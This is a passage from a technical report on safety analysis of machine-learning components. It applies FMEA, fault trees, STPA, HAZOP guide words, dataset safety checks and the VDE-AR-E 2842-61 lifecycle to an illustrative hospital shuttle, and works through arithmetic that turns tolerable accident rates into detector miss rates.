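HAZOP can also take a long time. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the number of combinations grows very rapidly if analysts consider too many deviations or too much detail, and success depends greatly on the analysts' ability. Six nodes with four attributes each and eleven guide words give 264 deviations, which would take a team 22 hours of meetings at five minutes per deviation.

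In an FMEA, engineers often rate each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice. A leak in the shuttle's brake hose might get 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. The shuttle's detector has one obvious failure mode, missing a pedestrian, and a single rating would have to cover every pedestrian it might miss, in all conditions. The risk priority number can also mislead, because a rare failure that kills (10 × 2 × 5) gets the same 100 points as a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5).

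A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to prevent. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how logic gates connect this event to component failures. Any one failure below an OR gate is enough to cause the event, while all the failures below an AND gate have to occur to cause it.

For the shuttle, the event is a failure to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Dangerous hardware failures contribute 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour through an OR gate. If somebody is in the path once an hour and the detector misses one such person in 100,000, this adds 10⁻⁵ per hour, 200 times as much as the hardware. The tree therefore shows that the manufacturer should work on the detector, but not how to improve it, because engineers can't divide the detector's misses into causes with known rates, as they can divide "brakes fail" into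 leaks and worn pads.

### STPA in four steps

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, credit it to Nancy Leveson at MIT and say that it covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. For the shuttle, the four steps are:

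1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injured pedestrian. The hazard is that the shuttle comes closer to a pedestrian than its stopping distance.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The controller commands the brakes, and the detector tells the controller who is in the road. The operator can override the controller.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** Analysts check each command for ways in which giving or withholding it would lead to a hazard.
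4. **Find causal scenarios.** Analysts ask why the controller would act in this way, and write requirements that prevent it.

In the third step, analysts check four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| The command "brake" is | Example |
|---|---|
| Withheld | A pedestrian is in the path and the controller does not brake |
| Given when it should not be | The shuttle brakes hard for a lamp post and a standing passenger falls |
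| Given too early or too late | The controller brakes when the pedestrian is 3 metres away |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The shuttle moves off while a man is still picking up his bag in front of it |

In one causal scenario for the first row, the detector finds a woman 12 metres ahead of the shuttle. She walks behind a parked laundry trolley, the detector loses her, and the controller deletes her from its list. The controller does not brake because it has no record of anything in the road. She then steps out 4 metres ahead of the shuttle, which needs 5 metres to stop.

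The resulting requirement could be: "If the detector loses a pedestrian less than 15 metres ahead, the controller shall slow the shuttle to 8 km/h until it has passed the place where they disappeared." At 8 km/h the shuttle can stop in about 1.9 metres, so it would no longer hit the pedestrian.

Every part in this scenario works as its developers intended, so an analysis limited to component failures would probably have missed the problem. The requirement also applies to the controller, so programmers can implement it and testers can check it.

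STPA is less helpful if the woman is in plain view and the detector still misses her. The analysts can write that the detector must find visible pedestrians, but they knew that before they started. To learn more, they have to examine how the detector was developed.

ISO includes an example of STPA in an annex to PAS 8800, but leaves hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and, for automated driving, TS 5083.

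### Analysing the training process

Manufacturers have long used process FMEA to look for mistakes in how they make a product rather than in the product itself. The text of TR 5469 adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests applying it to training, to find and remove sources of bias and limitation. The guidance, which takes up less than two pages, also suggests using HAZOP guide words to find failure modes, and lists the datasets, the model and the learning process among the things to consider. It mentions classification FMEA, a specialised version for detectors that sort objects into classes.

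In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) find this guidance insufficient and provide a template. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and list possible failures and countermeasures for each. The table shows four of these steps, with examples for the shuttle.

| Step | Possible failure | Countermeasure in the template | Example for the shuttle |
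|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Collection takes so long that the data are out of date, for instance because the season has changed | Set conditions for season, time of day and rain or snow | The images show summer clothing, but the service starts in November |
| Train model | Developers choose an unsuitable algorithm | Tune the algorithm's settings automatically | The network is too simple to recognise distant people |
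| Validate model | The test data depend on the training data | Collect an independent dataset | Both contain the same crossing on the same morning |
| Deploy model | The model learns something wrong in service and nobody notices | Do not let it learn in service | The detector learns to ignore people at a bus stop |

Suppose the team rates the summer images 9 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which multiply to 378. If it then schedules collection in every season, occurrence might fall to 2 and the product to 108. These scores help the team decide what to fix first. They don't show how many more pedestrians the detector will find, because the ratings describe the process and nobody has measured how each step affects the result.

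The countermeasures also vary in quality. Independent test data directly address the failure in the third row, but tuning the settings of an unsuitable algorithm, as in the second row, may improve it without making it suitable. Schmitt and colleagues present the template as one part of a larger safety case. They had not yet published an applied example, so the method's benefits had yet to be demonstrated.

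### Analysing the data

A careful training process can still leave gaps in the data, so PAS 8800 includes a safety analysis of the dataset itself. As Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues describe it, analysts look for shortcomings in the data that could make the system unsafe, and propose countermeasures. Each safety requirement for the AI should also be traceable to the dataset requirements that support it, and vice versa.

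If the detector has to find people who are partly hidden by trolleys, for example, the dataset needs pictures of such people. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) work through a similar requirement, that pedestrians in the dataset be at most 70% hidden, and test values close to the limit. A pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes, but one who is 70.1% hidden or wrongly annotated fails.

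These tests check the limit correctly, but the limit is only a maximum. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass, although a detector trained on it might never find the woman behind the trolley. The shuttle's developers would also need to set a minimum number of partly hidden pedestrians, such as 2,000 who are between 40% and 70% hidden.

A second requirement is for 10,000 fully annotated images. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated, which catches a gap in the annotation process that a count of images would miss. The paper also uses "error guessing", in which experts draw on experience to identify likely failures. Its example is a system that mistakes shadows for obstacles, which developers can test for with simulated shadows.

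The same paper examines what the publishers of well-known datasets have documented. For four collections of real driving data (KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open and DAIR-V2X), it finds explicit evidence that the data are intact and traceable, but only partial evidence that the labels are accurate or that the data represent the intended conditions. None of the four has explicit evidence that its training and test data are independent. The data may still be good, but a manufacturer that used them for the shuttle would have to produce the missing evidence itself, perhaps by checking whether the same streets appear in both sets.

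### Guide words for machine learning

Qi and colleagues adapt HAZOP instead of replacing it. They apply it at three levels: the whole system, the development process and the inside of the network. Their case study is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. They also add five guide words:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A setting or value is wrong | Someone labels a man on crutches as a cyclist |
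| Invalid | Data are invalid and may conflict with other components | The camera's clock runs ahead of the controller's |
| Incomplete | A value is incomplete | Only the upper half of an image arrives |
| Perturbed | An attacker has changed the data | Someone has tampered with the training images |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | A shape at dusk could be a child or a litter bin |

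"Incapable" is probably the most useful addition. The classical words describe how an actual value could differ from the correct one, which presupposes that a correct one exists. There may be no agreed correct label for the shape at dusk, so developers have to decide whether to treat it as a child, leave it out or record that they don't know what it is.

The three levels also help to trace causes. On the underwater vehicle, an erratic course is a hazard for the whole system, and one possible cause is the network misclassifying camera images. At the development level, the analysts find that labelling mistakes could explain the misclassification, and they propose checking the labels.

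The method is less informative inside the network, where the nodes are layers or groups of layers. One entry attributes wrong outputs to imprecise feature extraction and suggests using deeper layers, which could apply to almost any network and any task. Qi and colleagues accept that analysts can skip this level if they have dealt with all hazards at the other two. They also propose a probabilistic network to connect causes across the levels, but its probabilities are only illustrative.

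### Comparing techniques

Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA, but they don't report how many hours each technique took or how many hazards it found. A manufacturer with a limited budget therefore can't tell from their work which technique finds the most hazards for the least effort.

A direct comparison of HAZOP and STPA would need two teams of similar experience to analyse the same shuttle separately. Suppose the HAZOP team finds 30 hazardous scenarios in 60 hours and the STPA team finds 24 in 80 hours, with 18 scenarios on both lists. The HAZOP team finds more per hour, but the STPA team finds 6 that the HAZOP team missed. If the scenario with the woman behind the trolley is one of those 6, the extra 80 hours may be justified.

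The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed. If they searched independently and every scenario was equally easy to find, the total would be about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they found 36, so about 4 would remain. The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same scenarios, for example because neither includes anyone who uses a wheelchair.

Language models could reduce the effort of hazard analysis. *Integrating large language models for improved failure mode and effects analysis* presents a framework for using them in FMEA. It builds on earlier attempts at automation, including one by Peddi and colleagues (2023) that uses machine learning to predict risk priority numbers for new failure modes.

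For the shuttle, a language model could quickly draft entries for all 264 HAZOP deviations, which experts would then check. An expert can reject a false cause, but is less likely to notice that one is missing from a long, plausible draft. A fair test of such tools would include the checking time and count both false and missing entries. It would also compare the model's list with one that experts wrote without seeing the model's, since people who start from a draft may not look for what it left out.

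### One feature under three standards

The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of technique. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues use three standards to analyse a single feature, which lets a driver take their hands off the wheel on a motorway. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road right beside the motorway, but the system wrongly places it on the motorway and offers to steer. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

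| Standard | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Severity S2, exposure E2, controllability C2 | No ASIL; ordinary quality management is enough |
| ISO 21448 | Severity S2, controllability C2 | An assessment of the remaining risk is necessary |
| PAS 8800 | None of its own | Nine requirements for the AI component |

The first two analyses rate severity and controllability the same way but reach different results because the initial check under ISO 21448 ignores exposure, so analysts can't use it to dismiss a hazard just for being rare. Under ISO 26262, the feature would have needed ASIL A if analysts had rated exposure one step higher. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues conclude that engineers should still analyse an AI component under ISO 21448 when ISO 26262 assigns it no ASIL.

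The ISO 26262 analysis also relies on the driver, who is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. Analysts could not make this argument for the shuttle, because it has no driver.

One of the nine requirements is that the car must alert the driver and slow down within 100 milliseconds if the system's confidence that it is on a suitable road falls below 0.80. Another is that at least 99% of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the system makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors, while the other limit permits only one. Developers would have to ask which limit applies, or whether they measure different things.

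The paper presents the requirements as a proof of concept and assumes, without calculating, that the remaining risk was too high. It therefore shows how an analysis under one standard can miss a hazard that an analysis under another finds, but not how dangerous the feature is.

### When the harm is not bodily

All of these analyses examine hazards that lead to a collision. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, a draft standard on quality management, describes fundamental rights as those people have regardless of nationality, sex, origin, religion or any other status.

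The draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), deals with both kinds of risk in one process. It takes its principles from product safety and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as IEC 61508 does. Providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must set objective criteria for that judgment, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels.

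The draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft went to the national members for enquiry in May 2026. The German enquiry, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran from 11 September to 11 November.

Suppose the shuttle stops when someone at the roadside raises a hand. The detector recognises this gesture less reliably when the person uses a wheelchair, so the shuttle drives past one in twenty wheelchair users and one in a thousand other passengers. Nobody is injured, but patients who use wheelchairs find it harder to reach the hospital than other patients do.

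Testers can measure how often the shuttle drives past a patient, but it is less clear which event the probability should refer to. A patient has a 5% chance of being left behind on a given morning. If the harm is instead that the service treats disabled people worse, it is certain from the first day. Both descriptions of the harm are reasonable.

Severity is even harder to assess. Doctors can distinguish a bruise from a fractured hip, and engineers can estimate from impact speed which is more likely. But being left at the roadside may delay one patient by ten minutes and make another miss an appointment they had waited months for. A third may stop using the shuttle because the experience is humiliating. An analyst can rank these outcomes but has no common unit for measuring them.

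People do fill in such ratings. A matrix that MediaLaws (2025) published for a system called LoanLens gives each right a score for the intensity of the interference and another for the effort needed to remedy it. The average of the two is the severity, which is then multiplied by a score for probability. Some of the results before deployment are:

| Right | Intensity | Effort to remedy | Severity | Probability | Result |
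|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Freedom to conduct a business | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Right to marry and found a family | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4% |

The matrix makes the assessors' judgements visible, so others can challenge them. But every right in the pre-deployment matrix has the same probability score, so the rights differ only in their severity scores. Averaging also lets an easy remedy offset an intense interference, just as good security could offset poor safety in a single score for the shuttle.

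The equal results for dignity and business show a further problem, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights calls human dignity inviolable, whereas the law restricts business in many ways. Lawyers traditionally ask whether someone violated a right, which is a yes-or-no question, and whether a restriction was necessary and proportionate. A low probability does not answer either question. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) likewise traces the difficulties of regulating AI by risk mainly to the kind of risk involved, including risks to fundamental rights.

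Providers can therefore use probability and severity to decide which interferences to investigate first, especially when comparing cases that affect the same right, but these ratings are a poor basis for deciding what is acceptable. For bodily harm, the manufacturer could derive a limit from existing death rates, but there is no comparable figure for how many wheelchair users a shuttle may leave behind. If retraining the detector or adding a button at the stop would solve the problem at reasonable cost, it would be hard to call the interference necessary, however low its score.

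## A safety lifecycle extended to trustworthiness: VDE-AR-E 2842-61

Under the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, the shuttle's manufacturer would deal with collisions, leaked camera footage and wheelchair users left at the stop in one process instead of three. The rule follows the lifecycle of IEC 61508 from the first analysis to operation, but with trustworthiness in place of safety. The "61" in its name refers to IEC 61508, according to VDE's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the press release announcing the completed rule.

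### Authors and contents

A DKE working group with members from industry, research and consumer protection wrote the rule. The group's co-chairs, Henrik Putzer and Ralph Welge, each run a technology company. Putzer and Wozniak published the central ideas in 2020, while the group was still drafting the rule. It is in English and almost 600 pages long.

| Part | Subject | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms and concepts | July 2021 |
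| 2 | Management of the company, the project and the period after release | June 2021 |
| 3 | Development at solution level | July 2025 |
| 4 | Development at system level | July 2025 |
| 5 | Development at technology level | July 2025 |
| 6 | After release of the solution | June 2021 |

VDE released Parts 4 and 5 in July 2025, along with Part 3, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025). These are probably new versions, because all six parts were already on sale by September 2023. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, lists a seventh part, an application guide, as postponed.

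The rule applies to "autonomous/cognitive systems", its own term for systems that adapt their behaviour to complex surroundings without human control. They need not contain AI. The shuttle qualifies because it decides for itself when to brake. According to the Johner Institute, software that only looks for tumours in a scan does not qualify, even if it uses a neural network.

### Properties chosen for each project

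Part 1 defines trustworthiness as a combination of properties, which it calls aspects. Its examples include system safety, functional safety, security, usability, reliability, and legal and ethical compliance, and Putzer and Wozniak add privacy. Each project team selects its own set, which "remains unchanged throughout the project". The shuttle's team might choose safety, security, privacy, usability and equal treatment.

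This is more flexible than a fixed list. A warehouse robot without a camera may not need a privacy analysis. But a manufacturer could also leave out a property because it expects to do badly on it. The rule limits this freedom by requiring the team to consider user requirements and regulations. Pedestrians are not users, so the protection of their interests depends more on regulations and on how carefully the team studies the surroundings.

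Requiring the set to stay unchanged stops a manufacturer from dropping privacy when anonymisation turns out to be expensive. Read literally, the requirement also stops the team from adding equal treatment if they don't notice the problem affecting wheelchair users until testing.

A more basic difficulty is what "hazard" and "risk" mean. Putzer and Wozniak tell developers to analyse "trustworthiness hazards" and assess "trustworthiness risks", but the Johner Institute found neither word defined in the parts of the standard available in about 2021. The definitions in IEC 61508 do not fit, because they concern physical harm and leaked footage causes none. One team might therefore treat the camera itself as a privacy hazard because it films patients, while another considers only how the footage could leak.

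### One requirement on its way through the lifecycle

In the lifecycle's first phase, initiation, the team clarifies what it will build and who will use it. The later phases follow in logical order, and developers may repeat them. The example below shows how the shuttle's braking requirement moves through these phases, using illustrative figures.

The **solution level** is the main addition to the older lifecycle. The "solution" is the whole setting that the system is part of, which here includes the shuttle, its passengers, the operator, the pedestrians and the hospital road. Putzer and Wozniak place the origin of hazards at this level, because most hazards arise from putting a system into its surroundings. For example, a shuttle that endangers nobody on an empty test track can endanger pedestrians outside a hospital. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule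 as an attempt to look beyond the machine's connected parts to the whole system of people and technology.

The team first describes the shuttle from the outside, including which tasks it shares with people. The operator watches several shuttles and cannot react within half a second, so the shuttle has to brake by itself. It must stop before reaching any pedestrian in its path who is at least 5 metres ahead, with fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The team then describes the skills this takes: perceiving the pedestrian, deciding whether they are in the path, and braking. The team also settles conflicts between customer requirements, such as the hospital's wish for a service that is both fast and gentle.

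At the **system level**, engineers divide the requirement among the shuttle's parts. The hardware accounts for 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If the controller's software has no dangerous faults, the detector is allowed another 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With one pedestrian in the shuttle's path per hour, the detector can miss at most about one in 20 million.

Each requirement also gets a trustworthiness performance level (TPL), a single grade for how well the part has to perform. Putzer and Wozniak use one grade because they consider the separate properties mainly relevant to the analysis. A developer building one part of the shuttle needs to know what that part must achieve, and can trace the requirement back to find out why.

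At the **technology level**, specialists develop each part according to its kind:

| Kind of element | Requirement | Evidence that it is dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: brakes | Slow the shuttle by 3 metres per second every second | Failure rate, λ |
| Software: controller | Command braking if a reported pedestrian is in the path | Careful development and testing |
| AI: detector | Report every pedestrian at least 5 metres ahead | A proposed confidence value, λ_AI |

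**Integration and testing** happen in two stages. Engineers first test the system, perhaps by driving the shuttle towards dummies on a track. They then test the solution, with the operator at work and people in the road. The shuttle could pass the first stage and fail the second if the operator got used to needless stops and began to override them.

Before release, the team compiles an assurance argument that covers all the chosen properties. After release, the manufacturer monitors the shuttle and takes corrective and preventive action. To fix a problem, the team returns to the phase where it began. If the detector misses people on a new kind of scooter, that phase may be the collection of training data. If the hospital opens a new entrance and the crowds move, the team must return to the solution level.

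### AI as a third kind of element

In the interview *Artificial intelligence – for sure!*, Putzer says that AI adds a third type of failure, related to uncertainty, to random hardware failures and systematic software failures. The interview was published by fortiss, a research institute that helped develop the rule.

Putzer and Wozniak compare developing a neural network with developing a program. Choosing a type of AI is like choosing a programming language, and choosing the number of layers is like designing the program's architecture. The next step differs, because programmers write code to meet stated requirements, whereas a network has only its training data.

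The case for a third type of failure is weaker than the case for a separate process. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learned component, like other software, gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state. Its failures are therefore systematic. They look random only because nobody can predict which inputs it will receive. Developers still need different methods to prevent these failures, which is enough to justify a separate process.

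### The AI blueprint

This process is the AI blueprint, a template for developing elements with one kind of AI method. A neural network that learns from labelled images has little in common with a program that plans by logical rules, so each needs its own blueprint. All blueprints connect to the rest of the lifecycle in the same way, taking in requirements with their TPLs and delivering a finished element with evidence of its quality.

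Putzer and Wozniak's example is a blueprint for neural networks that learn from labelled data. For the shuttle's detector, developers would:

1. prepare separate data for training, validation and testing;
2. design the network;
3. train it, using the validation data to adjust its settings and decide when to stop;
4. check the trained network, first on the validation data and then on the test data;
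5. check that the finished detector performs its function, and hand it over for integration into the shuttle.

Each phase includes its own check. In the fortiss interview, Putzer describes how developers used heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a network most, and found that their network recognised pedestrians mainly by their feet. It would probably have missed people whose feet were hidden behind something, so the developers needed more training images of such people. The same check could prevent a collision on the hospital road, where laundry trolleys hide people's feet.

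Putzer and Wozniak go further and say that carrying out a blueprint provides a "guarantee to meet defined dependability requirements". The steps do not support so strong a claim, because they can reveal that a detector relies on feet but cannot show that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 20 million. *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) more cautiously presents methods and metrics for achieving higher confidence.

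### A failure rate for AI

The guarantee depends on λ_AI, the confidence value that the blueprint was meant to deliver with each element. Putzer and Wozniak modelled it on λ, the hardware failure rate in ISO 26262. If engineers knew λ_AI for the detector, they could add it to the rates for the camera, computer and brakes and compare the total with the target. The 2020 paper says that λ_AI must be calculated differently from λ, but leaves the calculation to later work.

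In October 2020, fortiss published *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a revised version of the paper by Putzer and Wozniak. It replaces λ_AI in the blueprint with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", again without a formula. The indicator is meant to show the trustworthiness that developers achieved through their methods, metrics and measures. If the indicator is only a grade, this is a step backwards, because engineers cannot add a grade to a failure rate. When VDE announced the completed rule three years later, Welge said the verification methods still had gaps.

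Kläs and colleagues supply much of the missing calculation, although only for safety and without presenting it as a version of λ_AI. They justify using probabilities for systematic faults by arguing that some faults will almost certainly remain in a learned component, and that testers can estimate how often these will cause a failure. In simplified form, their limit is:

probability of an unsafe output ≤ (t + l) × (1 − s − d) + s × (1 − e)

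Here t is the upper limit on the failure rate from a test, l is the proportion of wrong labels in the test data, and s is the proportion of use outside the operational design domain. While running, the system detects a proportion d of dangerous errors within the domain and a proportion e of use outside it. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the component always fails outside its domain and every wrong label hides a dangerous failure.

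The example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. Each row of the table adds one consideration to those above it.

| Consideration | Highest failure rate allowed in the test |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the domain, for instance in France | 0.15% |
| A monitor detects 30% of dangerous errors | 0.21% |
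| A location check detects about half of the use outside the domain | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

The table shows that checking labels can matter as much as improving the network. The calculation also needs experts to estimate how often the vehicle will leave its domain, because statistics alone usually cannot provide the figure. Kläs and colleagues advise against relying on advanced methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs, since nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain.

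A calculated value may still be far too high. If one pedestrian an hour was in the shuttle's path and the detector overlooked 0.2% of them, its failure rate would be 2 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 20,000 times the target for the whole braking function. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts the error rate of learned components in common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures; SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

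The figures are easier to reconcile where dangerous encounters are rare. safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains, allows its obstacle detection to fail 1% of the times it is needed, and treats this probability as 1 − recall. The project aims to match a human driver overall, and regional trains seldom meet obstacles. On the low-demand scale of IEC 61508, 1% is within SIL 1. The shuttle could not use this limit because it meets pedestrians all day.

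### Whether privacy and fairness can have a failure rate

Hardware failure rates are useful because they count similar events, stay fairly stable and can be added across parts. Some privacy requirements can be measured in nearly the same way. If the shuttle has to delete ordinary camera images within a day, testers can store 100,000 images and count how many remain after a day.

Deletion is a function that can fail, but many intrusions on privacy involve no failure. For example, the camera may film a patient entering a clinic exactly as its designers intended. Leaks caused by attackers have no stable rate, because a weakness may go unused for years, and then an attacker who finds it can copy the footage from every shuttle on the same day.

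Fairness usually concerns the difference between two groups' rates, and these differences can cancel out when parts are combined, rather than adding up as failure rates do. Suppose the detector overlooks the raised hands of 4% of wheelchair users, while the doors close too early for 4% of passengers on foot. Each part treats one group worse, but together they leave behind the same proportion of each group. The difference is therefore zero, even though the service is worse for both groups.

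Somebody also has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. In the fortiss interview, Putzer says that ethical goals have to come from the part of society that uses the product, and that the rule then shows how to implement them and demonstrate that a system meets them. This division of labour is reasonable. Safety engineers also depend on society to set their limits, but they start from death rates, and fairness has no equivalent figure.

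### Whether one level can carry several properties

A single performance level works if each requirement serves one property, but developers must know which property that is to interpret the level and choose a method. Suppose two requirements for the shuttle's image storage have the same high TPL. One is to keep the images from before a collision for investigators, and the other is to delete all other images within a day. Developers must take great care with both, but backup copies help with the first and make the second harder.

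A SIL can be linked to a table of methods because it always concerns the failure of a safety function, whereas a TPL would need a separate table for each property. Adler and Klaes doubt that such tables would work for AI, even if they covered only safety. The existing standards do not state how effective their software methods are, so nobody can select AI methods that are as effective as the software methods at the same level.

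One requirement can also serve two properties. For example, detecting wheelchair users in the road matters for both safety and equal treatment. Giving this requirement the stricter of the two levels may not be enough, because a detector could meet the safety limit on missed people even if everyone it missed was in a wheelchair. The team would need a second requirement that limits misses for this group. The TPL therefore works as a grade for individual requirements, provided that each stays linked to its property, but it can't replace separate targets.

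### Evidence of use

In the fortiss interview, published before the rule was complete, Putzer expected rail, aerospace, car and IT companies to apply it soon, and wanted to use their experience for a second version. Public evidence of such trials is scarce. In 2022, Adler and Klaes described the industry's acceptance of the rule as unclear, and a year later Welge was still calling on companies to test it.

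Manufacturers face little outside pressure to do so. The rule is not a harmonised standard, and the Johner Institute thought auditors were unlikely to demand it. In an article to which Putzer and Adler contributed, the institute still recommends the rule to developers because it covers the whole lifecycle, but finds the text academic in places. The section on choosing properties, for example, gives almost the same instruction, to define the properties that apply, as an objective, a task and an activity. An assessor can check that the shuttle's team has defined the properties, but gets little help in judging whether it chose well.

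The rule's length of 600 pages is a further obstacle. According to fortiss' *success story VDE-AR-E 2842-61*, the rule should help small and medium-sized companies in particular, but they are the least able to assign someone to study it. Putzer wanted the second version to keep these companies from getting caught up in bureaucracy.

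## From a tolerable accident rate to a model metric and a test size

The shuttle's braking function may fail less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a limit derived from the risk of death on the hospital road. But developers cannot train a detector on failures per hour. They need to know how many pedestrians it may miss, and testers need to know how many encounters they must observe to check this. Both numbers follow from the hourly limit by simple arithmetic, but only if certain assumptions hold. The most doubtful one is that failures are independent of each other. (The shuttle's figures are again illustrative.)

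### Dividing the target

An encounter here means that a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path and the shuttle has to stop. Suppose the road is busier than in the earlier examples, with ten encounters an hour, and the manufacturer has added a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The lidar stops the shuttle for any obstacle in its path without using the camera or the detector, so the shuttle hits someone only if both the detector and the lidar fail.

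| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Failures allowed per hour | 10⁻⁷ |
| Encounters per hour | 10 |
| Failures allowed per encounter | 10⁻⁷ / 10 = 10⁻⁸ |
| Encounters in which the lidar stop fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| Encounters in which the detector may fail | 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 |

Without the lidar, the detector could miss at most one pedestrian in 100 million. Adding this fairly ordinary second sensor makes the allowed miss rate a thousand times higher. The calculation leaves out brake failures, which would keep the car from stopping even if both sensors detected the pedestrian. Brake and other hardware failures together could account for half of the tolerable accident rate.

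### When one cause defeats both sensors

The last step in the table optimistically assumes that the lidar is just as likely to work when the detector fails as at any other time. A black coat that is hard to see in a camera image may also reflect little laser light. Spray from a passing lorry can obscure both sensors, and both may have trouble detecting a person lying on the road.

Suppose that 1% of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the lidar. In the other 99%, the lidar still fails once in 1,000 times. The probability that the system fails in an encounter is then:

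10⁻⁵ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

This is eleven times the limit, even though the detector and the lidar each meet their own requirement. Buying a better lidar would hardly help. Even if the lidar failed independently of the detector only once in 10,000 times, the system would still fail about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ times per encounter, because almost all of the remaining failures have a shared cause. The manufacturer would have to reduce the detector's misses to about one in 1.1 million, or find a second sensor with different weaknesses, such as a thermal camera, which responds to body heat and not to the colour of a coat.

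Hardware engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of failures that affect both channels. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating it from features of the design, such as whether the channels have separate cables. An engineer who used this method for the shuttle would still have to find out how often a black coat makes both sensors fail.

### Why a miss rate per image misleads

Datasets usually consist of labelled images, so developers tend to report how many pedestrians a detector misses per image. The limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to encounters, each of which produces many images. To convert one figure into the other, engineers have to know how often misses occur in a row.

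Suppose the detector misses 3% of pedestrians per image. Someone who steps out about 6 metres ahead appears in only three images before the shuttle is too close to stop. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing this person in all three is 0.03³ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. But a detector that misses someone in one image will probably miss them in the next. If each miss makes the next one 80% likely, the chance is 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.9%, about 700 times higher.

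The table compares three detectors that all miss 3% of pedestrians per image. The last column is for a pedestrian who is visible from 20 metres away and so appears in about 35 images.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Missed in all 3 images | Missed in all 35 images |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Practically zero |
| 80% | 1.9% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 2.4% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

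For the person who is visible from far away, raising this chance from 80% to 90% makes a missed encounter about 55 times as likely. Halving the miss rate per image would only halve the risk. Developers should therefore pay more attention to how long misses last than to how many there are. Testers can measure the length of misses only on video, since randomly collected still images contain no sequences.

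Even this model is too simple, because some people are hard to detect in every image.

### A worked example from aviation

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) presents a similar calculation for an aircraft. A camera on the aircraft films the ground ahead during taxiing, and a neural network checks the images for "No Entry" signs. If it detects one, the system warns the pilots that they are approaching a restricted area. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure, which is allowed to occur once in 1,000 flight hours.

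A fault tree gives the sign detection a share of this limit. After allowing for an average of two signs per flight, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ taxi runs, or one in 5,000. The derivation of the network's requirements then has three steps:

1. **Count the images.** From the taxiing speed, the pilots' reaction time and the braking distance, engineers calculate that the network has 12 images in which to find the sign.
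2. **Choose a rule for confirming a detection.** The system accepts that a sign is there if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore overlooks the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.
3. **Calculate the miss rate.** If the misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of 7 or more misses. It reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 10%.

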